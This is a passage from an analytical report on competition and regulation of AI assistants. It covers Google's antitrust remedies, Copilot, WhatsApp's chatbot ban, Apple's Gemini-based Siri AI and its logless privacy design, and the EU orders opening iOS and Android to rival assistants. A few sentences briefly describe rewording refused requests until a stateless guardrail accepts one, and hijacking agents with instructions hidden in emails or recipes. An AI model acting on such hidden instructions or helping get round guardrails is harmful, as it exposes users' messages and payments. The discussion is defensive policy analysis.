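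On this evidence, a screen for choosing an assistant would do little for an assistant that users have never tried. Changing the default does more, because some people find they like the new product and others never get round to removing it. In AI, however, people tried ChatGPT first, so for a while Gemini was in Bing's position. Search defaults may also be stronger than assistant defaults, because users reach a search engine just by typing in the address bar but normally have to decide to open a chatbot. AI Overviews are closer to a search default because they appear unasked. Comscore found them on 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025, according to Guaglione.

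In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through deals that made it the exclusive default on other companies' phones and browsers. At the remedies hearings the following spring, the Justice Department argued that Google would use the same method with Gemini. A Google executive testified that the company had been paying Samsung since January 2025 to preinstall the Gemini app.

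Mehta's September 2025 decision covered Gemini even though the original case was about search. He barred exclusive distribution deals for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not withhold the Play app store from phone makers that decline to install Gemini, or forbid them to offer a competing assistant alongside it. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. But Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for placement. A later, more detailed judgment limited default deals to one year.

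OpenAI can therefore bid for a place on Samsung's phones each year, against a company with far more money. The limits on contracts also do not stop Google from adding AI to its own search engine, where it reaches the most people. Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's records to estimate how sharing Google's query and click data would affect Bing, and expected only a modest effect on Bing's market share.

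Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for the data-sharing duties to be paused during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states involved cross-appealed in February, which allowed them to seek the stronger remedies Mehta had refused. The appeals put the whole remedies ruling in doubt, including the rules for Gemini.

### Why Copilot did not catch up

Microsoft had an early start, access to OpenAI's models, and its software on most of the world's office computers. It still gained little in search. Bing's worldwide share rose from about 3% to about 4% in the two years after Microsoft added a chatbot to it, according to StatCounter.

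Copilot's rank among chatbots differs between two Comscore reports for March 2026. One ranked it third on US desktop computers, with 5 million visitors against ChatGPT's 34 million and Gemini's 11 million. Rallies' *Comscore Reports 1,858% Claude Growth and 55% ChatGPT Conversation Increase*, an automated summary of the other report, gives Copilot 44 million desktop visitors, behind ChatGPT's 87 million but ahead of Gemini's 30 million. The larger count may include Copilot where it appears inside Microsoft's other products, which would mean that many people come across it there but few seek it out.

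Bundling can inflate the numbers further. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its household Office subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Households that stayed on the more expensive plan were paying for Copilot even if no one in them had opened it.

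The workplace version is a better measure of demand, because employers have generally had to buy it on top of Office. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for it, about 3% of the more than 450 million business seats it had sold for Office and related software.

Microsoft's lack of a phone platform explains some of this, but perhaps not much. In the figures Rallies summarises, AI assistants reached 36% of desktop users but only 23% of mobile users, so Microsoft was behind on the machines where it should have been strongest. A likelier reason is that Copilot ran largely on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT, so it offered ChatGPT users little beyond a connection to their Office files. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the drug company Amgen had planned to give Copilot to 20,000 employees, but a year later staff were turning to ChatGPT, though Copilot remained useful alongside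 Microsoft programs such as Outlook and Teams.

Pew's figures by age fit this account. Copilot's share barely varies among adults under 65, at 17% to 22%, as one might expect of a product people encounter at work. ChatGPT's share falls from 61% of those under 30 to 37% of those aged 50 to 64. Copilot conversations are also longer, at 7.1 prompts each in March against 4.9 for ChatGPT, according to Comscore. Office is a valuable complementary asset for work on Office documents, but it has not led people to take their other questions to Microsoft.

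### Personal data, and WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

An assistant with access to a user's email and calendar can do more for her. Pichai credits some of the Gemini app's popularity to personalised features, such as a daily briefing and an agent called Gemini Spark. So far, though, rival assistants can also use data held by the platforms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) shows ChatGPT connecting to Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook and Teams with the user's permission, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describes a link that lets it read and send iCloud mail. The company that holds the data can usually change the terms of these connections, and Meta has shown that this can happen quickly.

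For a time people could message ChatGPT, Copilot and smaller assistants on WhatsApp through an interface that Meta had built for businesses to talk to customers. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to bar companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose chatbot, effective 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about an order. Meta kept its own assistant, which it had built into WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025.

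Meta said that chatbots strained systems designed for other uses, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and their own websites. The second point is fair for OpenAI, which said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, a small number compared with its total users. It is much less fair for a start-up like Spain's Luzia, which built its following on WhatsApp.

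Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose a similar temporary order, because its preliminary view was that the ban could seriously and irreparably harm competition. Temporary orders are rare in EU competition law, but a final decision can take years, and users will have formed their habits by then.

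Meta partly gave way by letting chatbots back in for a fee, first in Italy and then, from March 2026, across Europe for a year. The Italian fee was about seven US cents for each message from the bot. At five replies, close to ChatGPT's average, a conversation would cost 35 cents, which a free assistant would struggle to earn back. So an order to admit competitors may achieve little unless the regulator also controls the fee.

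### OpenAI's own routes to users

OpenAI has tried to depend less on other companies' platforms. Its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if the court made Google sell it. Six months later, OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) argued that a person's work, tools and context come together in the browser, so a browser built around ChatGPT could become a much better assistant.

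Atlas lasted less than ten months. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the browser, and its post *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to save their bookmarks before 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) calls this a reshuffle more than a retreat, since OpenAI moved the features into a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser. OpenAI also updated an extension that puts ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar. Its agent can still work on the web, but people no longer have to switch browsers to use it. Those who choose the extension once again reach ChatGPT through Google's browser.

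OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, avoid the user's device in another way. They are software agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. A phone's permission settings do little to restrict an agent that reads a calendar through a direct connection from a data centre, but the calendar's owner must still accept that connection. OpenAI has also made Dots available through Slack and Microsoft Teams, presumably because its customers' colleagues are there. At first, Dots were available only on some of the more expensive plans.

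OpenAI's hardware is further off. In 2025 it bought the device company co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, for about $6.5 billion. According to MacRumors, by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had not released a device and was in court with Apple, each company accusing the other over trade secrets.

### How far absorption has gone

Google has largely absorbed AI into its search business. It put AI answers in front of billions of people despite the risk to its ad sales, and its revenue from search and related advertising still grew 17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that in the third quarter Pichai credited AI features with the strongest growth in queries for five years. Google could be earning less on each AI answer without it showing in these totals, and Pichai has said that the company builds the experience first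 and makes money from it later. But there is no sign yet of customers leaving.

Platform owners have a growing minority of assistant use, nearly all of it Google's. ChatGPT and Claude together took 61% of the prompts in Comscore's June data, and people mostly reach both through their developers' own apps and websites. Google's success came after its models had become competitive, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to Android and Search. Microsoft, which had the distribution but no distinctive product, did much worse.

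Microsoft has still profited. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed as part of the deal to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The arrangement resembles Eli Lilly's insulin deal with Genentech, except that OpenAI reaches most of its users directly.

Agents could still shift users toward or away from the platform owners. Google is bringing agents to Search next, where people won't have to install anything, while OpenAI is selling agents that depend little on the user's own device. For now, a regulator that supervised only the owners of operating systems, browsers and search engines would miss most of what Americans type into chatbots. To see the rest, it would also need to deal with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the number of companies would still be small.

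## Apple's Siri, built on Google's Gemini

Unlike Google, Apple had no competitive model of its own to put on its phones. When it turned to Google, it still had not released the better Siri it had promised in 2024. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). The resulting assistant, Siri AI, came out with iOS 27 on 14 September.

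Apple and Google have not confirmed how much Apple pays to use Gemini. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple pays about $1 billion a year, and a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari, according to evidence in the US search case. The two payments buy different things, since the search default brings Google advertising income immediately, but the gap suggests that a place on the iPhone is worth much more than the AI model supplied for it.

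### What Apple shipped

Siri AI runs on the devices that already supported Apple's earlier AI features, which for phones means the iPhone 15 Pro and later. The strongest on-device features need newer hardware. When Apple announced them in June, only the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro qualified among phones, according to techyes' *Apple siri ai update wwdc* (2026). Siri AI launched in English, and 9to5Mac listed French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. Apple has not launched Siri AI in China.

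Apple describes a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so most of it can stay in the phone's storage rather than in its much smaller working memory. Two more, one for general requests and one for images, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud.

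Apple's AI chief, Amar Subramanya, says in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) that Apple trained the four models built for Apple chips on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Gemini's frontier models. This is distillation, in which one model learns by imitating a stronger model's answers. The iPhone therefore doesn't contain Google's assistant, but its models have picked up some of Gemini's behaviour, possibly including some of its faults.

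In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred the main server model's text answers on 64.7% of prompts, against 8.7% for its 2025 predecessor, which was a weak starting point. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, still found the models "subpar compared to the competition" and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But he credits Siri with three advantages that no other company can match. It is built into the device, has access to the user's personal context, and can act in the apps the user already has. By early December, Siri AI had been out for less than three months, which is too short to tell whether these advantages will make up for a weaker model.

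Someone who prefers ChatGPT can open its app or, on recent iPhones, assign it to the Action button on the side. The previous Siri could also pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agreed. Switching takes a second, but ChatGPT does not get Siri's access to the user's messages or other apps. In Japan, where a smartphone competition law took full effect in December 2025, Apple also lets users start another voice assistant with the side button that normally calls Siri, but Siri keeps its advantage in access to messages and other apps.

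### From a message to a taxi

Suppose a user asks Siri to find the flight her brother mentioned in a message and order a taxi to meet it. 01net's *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*, a reprint of Apple's launch release, describes three components that run on the phone. A system orchestrator determines how to handle the request, the Spotlight index helps it find the brother's message, and the App Toolbox provides the actions it can take in apps. The taxi company must have chosen to offer such an action through App Intents, the Apple framework developers use to declare what their app can do and what information it needs.

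If the phone's own model can handle the task, the request goes no further than the taxi app. For harder tasks, the orchestrator contacts Apple's server models, as Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explains in *Craig Federighi Details Apple's Collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Apple uses Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and for "agentic tool use", in which the model operates other software. So the requests in which Siri does the most for a user are also the most likely to go to a Google data centre.

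Google cannot read Siri requests on the servers it hosts for Apple if the system works as designed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires these servers to keep nothing after answering a request, and it allows nobody, including Apple's and Google's engineers, privileged access to a running machine. An attacker should not be able to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The phone sends data only to software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine on Google's premises. Where a tampered component could leak user data, Apple relies on proofs from at least two independent vendors. Apple said in June that the Google-hosted servers would reach the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

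The model's decision then has to become an order in the taxi app. The taxi company receives a time and a pickup point but not the brother's message. Because the order arrives through App Intents, the app can detect that it did not come from a tap on its own screen. This partly meets Chan and colleagues' call for agent identifiers.

| Party | What it can see | What it can record | What it can stop |
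|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Not the content of requests on the servers | Counts and technical data, not content | A type of request, an app's access, or all of Siri AI |
| Google | That its machines are running, not what they process | Hardware and network data | The servers as a whole, not one request |
| Taxi company | The order and the customer's account | The order | The order, or all orders through Siri |
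| User | Her request and its result | What her phone keeps | The order, if Siri asks her first |

### Safety without logs

Apple can still prevent some misuse. It runs guardrail models in different languages. These models can refuse a request without storing it. Apple also limits how often people can use features that need the large server models, and sells higher limits with most iCloud+ subscriptions. This makes bulk misuse slower and more expensive.

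However, a guardrail that keeps no record of requests cannot link one to another. If a user rewords a refused request forty times until a version gets through, a company that stores conversations can notice the pattern and close the account. Apple cannot notice it, because its servers handle each attempt separately. If a criminal sent thousands of people an email with hidden instructions for Siri, Apple also could not find the affected requests by searching its logs. It would have to learn of the attack from victims, app makers or security researchers.

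In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on the phone for known images of child abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud, and alert Apple to accounts with enough matches. Critics objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The same objection would apply more strongly to a system that reported suspicious requests to Siri, because a request can draw on anything in a person's messages.

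For most conversations, Apple's choice seems reasonable. People would be reckless to give an assistant all their messages if its operator kept copies, and someone who wants an AI's help with a serious crime would get more from a stronger model. The choice is harder to defend for agents, because the danger comes from what the agent can access. Even a mediocre model can do damage if an attacker takes control of it while it has access to messages and payments.

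Apple promises not to look at users' requests, and outsiders can check this more thoroughly than they can check most AI services. Apple also publishes its server software, which makes it hard for the company to start logging requests in secret, even on a government's orders. But regulators have no comparable way to find out how often Siri does something harmful. The best remaining evidence is in the records of companies such as the taxi firm and on users' phones. Since 2024, owners have been able to export a report of the requests their phone sends to Apple's servers.

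### Who answers for a harmful action

If Siri sent the brother's private message to the taxi driver, the cause could be a flaw the model learned from Gemini, a flaw introduced by Apple's training, or the taxi app's poor description of its action. The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, so the first step is to decide which role each company has.

Apple is clearly the provider of the AI system, since it sells Siri under its own name. The provider of the model is less certain. The January wording, "based on Gemini", suggests that Apple modified Google's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of it only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Subramanya's account suggests instead that Apple trained its own models with Gemini as the teacher model, which would make Apple the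 provider of both model and system. In that case, Google's duty under the Act to inform companies that build its model into their products might not cover Apple, which would then depend on its contract to learn about Gemini's weaknesses.

The third role, deployer, may be unfilled. The Act's definition excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as the woman ordering a taxi, and no one else takes on the deployer's duties for her.

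Siri is a partial exception to the knowledge gap that worries Gardhouse and colleagues, because Apple both adapted the models and controls the phone. But Apple cannot read what people ask the server models to do, so it knows less about actual use than the later company in the chain is supposed to know under the Act's division of labour.

The AI Act also gives victims no right to compensation, but new EU rules on product liability do in some cases. They cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and hold the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of negligence. They apply to injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not to purely financial losses such as the fare for an unwanted taxi. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, but courts have yet to decide whether Gemini is a component of a model that learned from its answers. Apple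 is easier to sue because its name is on the product, but a claimant would still have to show what Siri did, and Apple's servers will have kept no record of it.

### Why iPhones in the EU do not have it

Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones or iPads. It is also unavailable on Apple Watches, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give other companies the same access to iOS and iPadOS features that its own services have. This requirement does not apply to macOS.

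Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the delay on the regulators' reading of this duty. Apple says that as soon as it launched Siri AI, it would have to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate other apps, without adequate safeguards. Security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. A rival's assistant could also send a user's messages to servers that lack the protections Apple built for its own. Apple proposed giving other assistants the same capabilities as Siri through an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. It asked to launch Siri AI while it introduced the intermediary over 18 months.

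Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reports that Apple made the proposal in November 2025 but had not built the software and wanted approval before starting. Wanting approval first is fairly ordinary, because such an intermediary would be expensive to build and a company that misreads the Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission replied that the decision was Apple's alone. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* says that nothing in the Act prevents a launch, as long as other developers get equivalent access, subject to the user's consent. It adds that Apple made no concrete, compliant proposal and asked only for an exemption of 18 months or more. The Act does not provide for such an exemption, and the Commission fears that it would entrench Apple just as the market for AI assistants is forming. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European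 Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier compared the request to asking a police officer for permission to speed. In response to Apple's security argument, a Commission spokesperson said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards (Euronews, 2026).

Apple and the Commission agree on more than their statements suggest. Apple accepts that rivals should eventually have Siri's capabilities, and the Commission accepts that a platform may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. They disagree about whether Siri may have those capabilities first. Apple's security argument is a good reason to delay rivals' access until the intermediary is ready, but it doesn't justify giving Siri the market to itself in the meantime. Eighteen months is a long head start when people are still choosing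 an assistant, as the Commission also concluded about WhatsApp.

Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is releasing Siri AI on the Mac, a more open system. This supports Apple's claim that the law caused the delay, since the law's requirement doesn't apply there. But it weakens the claim that giving other companies' software broad access is too dangerous to allow, because Mac users can already grant much of that access.

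The Trusted System Agent would also be an oversight point. Every rival assistant that wanted Siri's powers on an iPhone would have to go through one layer of software, where Apple could require confirmation of a purchase or cut off a hijacked agent. Apple would then be policing its competitors, while Siri might not have to pass through the layer, since Apple describes it as a route for other assistants. The Commission would need a way to check whether Apple's reasons for refusing access were honest. It wrote detailed rules of this kind for Google in July, when it ordered the company to open 11 Android features to rival AI services.

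The tone between Apple and the EU has softened since June. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June, which Stanciuc (2026) described as constructive in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. By October Apple was also calling its work with the EU constructive, as Schwuchow (2026) noted in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. But Apple kept a new home device, the HomeView, off the EU market.

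Some observers doubt that the law is the whole explanation. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Siri AI may have been unfinished, with many languages missing even from the test version. That may have made it easier for Apple to wait, but it could have launched in Ireland in September, and in France, Spain and Portugal once it added their languages on 26 October. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on Brussels. At the beginning of October, Gurman thought the delay would last at least another five months, which would mean a launch around March 2027 at the earliest. In early December the dispute still appeared unresolved, and Apple had given no launch date.

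## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. Google had already put Gemini on Android phones across the EU, where it used parts of the operating system that competitors could not reach. Apple, by contrast, could hold Siri AI back from European iPhones while it argued with the Commission. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google may require an assistant to obtain a certificate before it gets the most powerful kinds of access. Google, which has its own AI agent, will therefore do much of the work of deciding which agents can operate Android phones in the EU.

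### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA attaches duties to particular products, which the Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach consumers. In September 2023 it designated several Google products, including Android, Search and Chrome, but no chatbot. Google's duties towards rival assistants therefore come from owning Android.

Article 6(7) requires a platform owner to give other companies free and effective interoperability, with the same access that its own services have. Apple and the Commission are disputing how this duty applies to Siri. An owner that restricts interoperability to protect the system has to justify the restriction.

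The European Commission can use a specification procedure to shorten arguments with a company over what counts as "effective", which can take years. The procedure gives the Commission six months to spell out what the company must do. According to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission opened the case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and then took comments from other companies and the public. The final measures bind Google, but the procedure cannot end in a fine because it does not examine whether Google has broken the law. If Google failed to carry out the measures, the Commission could open an ordinary enforcement case, which can end in a fine.

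### A grocery order in eleven features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts the 11 features into four groups: invocation, context, actions and resources. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a legal analysis from the week after the decision, counts 12 because it lists access to Google's own apps separately.

The order lets rival assistants register their own wake words on Android, which reserved always-on listening for Google's assistants. Suppose a woman in Lyon prefers ChatGPT to Gemini and wants it to order the week's food while she is cooking. Gemini would answer to "Hey Google" even with her phone's screen off. Without this change, she would have to dry her hands and open the app to use ChatGPT. The order also opens the long press on the home button, which Google kept for services such as Circle to Search. With a recipe on the screen, she could hold the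 button and ask ChatGPT to buy the ingredients.

The assistant then needs information about what is missing from her kitchen, which three features can provide. The first is search across a shared store on the phone, where some apps keep their data. Google's services can search this store all at once. A rival will be able to do so too and find her shopping list, if both she and the list app allow it to be shared. The second, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant make suggestions unprompted. If her partner writes that they are out of milk, it could offer to add milk to the order. The third is ambient data, the live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. She could point the camera at the open fridge and ask what she needs.

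To place the order, ChatGPT needs the features for actions. If the supermarket has prepared its app for assistants, ChatGPT can send it a structured command through an Android system called App Functions, much as Siri does through App Intents. Google must make eight of its own apps available in this way, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, so ChatGPT could also add the delivery time to her calendar.

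If the supermarket has prepared nothing for the assistant, the assistant can fall back on screen automation. Android opens the supermarket's app in a separate virtual window, where the assistant reads the screen and imitates taps while the user does something else on the phone. Google had kept this ability for its own services. Whether the supermarket may block an assistant that uses its app this way is a separate legal question. System integration, the last feature in the group, lets the assistant change the phone's settings, for example to silence calls until dinner is over.

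None of this works if Android stops the assistant when the screen turns off, so the background execution feature gives rivals the same freedom as Google's apps to keep running. The other two resource features concern AI models small enough to run on the phone. One lets rivals use models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano, with performance as good as Google's own services get, and the other lets them install their own.

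Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It may not reserve them for the phone's default assistant or hide them behind awkward settings. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

| Group | Open to any app | Google may require a certificate |
|---|---|---|
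| Invocation | Long press on the home button; always-on wake words | None |
| Context | Ambient data | Shared store of app data; context-aware intelligence |
| Actions | None | Structured commands to apps; screen automation; system integration |
| Resources | Models already on the phone; a rival's own models; background execution | None |

### How an assistant gets its certificate

Google may limit the five "restricted features" in the right-hand column to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. The standards must apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

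Google must first write the standards, publishing draft terms by 1 February 2027 for other companies and the Commission to comment on, and final terms by 1 May. The Commission's measures already outline what the terms may cover. According to the passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes, an assistant must be capable enough to act on a user's intentions by itself, and "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection. Its developer must have a process for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack, and must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI.

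Google must accept applications from 1 May. A developer can apply to Google or to a trusted certification authority, an outside certifier that Google has approved. The assessor must finish within four weeks of receiving the application. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Other kinds of software can request the same features through a separate process.

Google must have most of the features working in the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. A developer that applied on the first day and waited the full four weeks would have about two months left to prepare its launch. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

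After an assistant has passed, Google can still temporarily suspend its access to the restricted features if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Google can also revoke a certificate, whoever issued it. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a separate body, which Google appoints.

A user can opt out of certification for a particular service, which then gets the restricted features on that user's phone without being certified.

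Google will have to specify in its terms how long a certificate stays valid when the assistant changes. A developer can replace the model on its servers overnight, and the new one may be vulnerable to tricks that the old one resisted. If every new model needs another four-week assessment, rivals will lag behind Gemini unless Google's own updates are delayed as long. If new models need no assessment, the certificate will soon be based on tests of a model that is no longer in use.

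### A licence from a competitor

An assistant needs the Android certificate to operate other apps on the phone. For agents, this matters more than a place in an app store, which lets people install the assistant. Revoking the certificate is also a milder penalty than removing the assistant from the store. If ChatGPT lost its certificate, the woman in Lyon could still ask it how long to roast a chicken, but it could no longer buy anything for her in the supermarket's app.

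Google has a conflict of interest because it oversees assistants that compete with its own. It writes the terms, approves the outside certifiers and appoints the appeals body, and it can suspend a rival on evidence it has gathered itself.

Google competes with these assistants and could gain an advantage without refusing any of them. It could ask for one more document near the end of the four weeks, or suspend an assistant for two weeks over a doubtful report. By the time the developer won its appeal, some of its users would have gone back to Gemini. Honest mistakes could do the same damage. Wolters Kluwer compares the suspension power to Play Protect, Google's system for disabling harmful apps remotely, which has wrongly flagged legitimate ones. It also points out that the measures do not define how strong the evidence for a suspension must be.

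The Commission has put some limits on Google. Developers can go to an outside certifier, the Commission will see the draft terms, and Google must report regularly on its progress over two years. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, adds that Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions as everyone else's.

The scheme will cover less than Android's market share suggests. Certification will cover agents that operate the phone, except where the user has opted out. An assistant that only answers questions in its own app doesn't need a certificate, and neither do OpenAI's Dots when they work from a data centre through a direct connection to someone's email or calendar.

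### Microphones, scams and consent

Google objects that the measures are too loose. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) set out the Android security team's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. ChatGPT and Claude now run on Android as ordinary apps, each in a sandbox that blocks access to other apps' data. Deeper access comes through partnerships with phone manufacturers, which vet the assistant first. They argue that the order would replace this vetting with a weaker system at a time when scammers also have AI, and cite the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's figure of $442 billion lost to scams in a year. Twelve security specialists signed the post in support of closer consultation with experts. Several work for companies that test and certify products, the kind of company most likely to gain business from a certification scheme.

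The existing arrangement puts competitors at a disadvantage because they need a deal with a manufacturer to get deep access for their assistants, and Google has been paying the largest manufacturer, Samsung, to preinstall Gemini.

Google's most specific complaint is about the microphone, camera and screen. Access to these falls under ambient data, one of the six features that need no certificate, and Kleidermacher and Liderman say that any unvetted app could have "continuous, hidden background access" to them. The Commission's account differs on whether that access would be hidden, since other apps get it under the same consent and awareness conditions as Google's services and would have to show that they are listening if Gemini has to.

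According to Bologa, the Commission rejected Google's request to restrict these features because rivals need only the access that Google already has. That is a good reason to admit OpenAI, but it doesn't address malicious apps. The six features are open to any app, including one that a criminal has disguised as a torch or a game. Google can still ask the Commission again for restrictions.

The opt-out worries Google for similar reasons. A scammer posing as a pensioner's bank could talk her through switching off the protection, and an uncertified app could then operate her real banking app by screen automation. Criminals already do something similar on Android by persuading people to grant malware accessibility permissions, which exist for disabled users and let an app read the screen and press buttons. This supports Google's warning about what criminals want, but it also shows that Android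 has for years let people consent to something nearly as dangerous.

The Commission relies on the user's consent and existing laws to address these risks. The main ones are the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to design software and devices securely. Both laws give OpenAI or Meta good reason to comply, but they do little to deter a fraudster abroad, whom no European authority is likely to fine. Kraakman thought intermediaries should have duties in this situation, where penalties on the wrongdoer don't work. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act also start late, in December 2027, about four months after the features have to open.

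Consent protects users less well with agents than with ordinary apps. Bologa observes that a user can understand why an assistant asks to listen to a conversation and still have no way to judge whether it will keep the recording safe. An agent carrying out a task with many steps may also ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests.

Abolishing the opt-out would give Google the final decision on what people may run on phones they own. Delaying the opt-out by a day might be enough to protect users from scams. A scammer posing as a bank employee would have to keep the victim convinced overnight, while someone who really wanted an uncertified assistant would lose very little by waiting. Google would have to persuade the Commission that the delay was a proportionate safeguard, because the measures forbid unnecessary friction for rivals.

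Google also says that outside certifiers could grant access without any oversight from Google or the manufacturers, but this is hard to square with its powers to approve those certifiers and revoke their certificates. It seems to lack a veto over each application, and Kleidermacher and Liderman ask that Google have the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. If it did, applying to an outside certifier would no longer protect a rival from Google's self-interest.

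### Can anyone check how Google runs it?

Google thinks it has too little control, whereas Wolters Kluwer thinks Google has too much. Wolters Kluwer's argument uses a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the authority looks for problems itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives outsiders the information and means to complain, and responds when they do. Fire alarms are cheaper and suit a regulator with few staff. The analysis finds that the Commission moved towards police patrols in three ways between its April draft and its July decision.

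The first was certification, which the draft did not contain. An official can test fairly quickly whether a rival's software has been given a particular permission. No comparable test exists for whether an assistant is "adequately hardened", so Google has to judge each case, and the Commission then has to decide whether Google judged fairly.

The Commission also dropped some requirements for Google to provide specific APIs, the documented interfaces through which one program calls another. The draft required Google to create or open an API for wake words, while the final text requires only that rivals be able to register a wake word. Anyone can call an API to check whether it works as documented. To check an outcome like this, the Commission may have to run a rival assistant and Gemini through the same tasks and compare them.

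The public will also see less of Google's progress reports. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of report, including a monthly one, as each fell due. Google now has to do so automatically only for the final report on each feature. The Commission can request publishable versions of the others, but if it doesn't, rivals won't see those reports and can't point out what is wrong with them.

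The first of these changes is the easiest to defend. An API test can show whether a rival has the same access as Gemini, but not whether it would ignore an instruction hidden in a recipe. Any security check on agents will involve some judgement, and the April draft's alternative was to open these features without certification. The loss of the reports is harder to justify, because Google could have published them with little effort.

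The decision also departs from the Commission's earlier position. When the Commission specified in March 2025 how Apple must open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones, it said that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). It also said that "integrity" did not cover data protection and cybersecurity in general, and that a company could not refuse access merely because it did not trust outsiders. Google's certification terms may now cover all of these matters. Wolters Kluwer suspects that the Commission sees agents as a different kind of risk from watches. That view is sensible, but the Commission had not published its full reasoning when it issued the measures.

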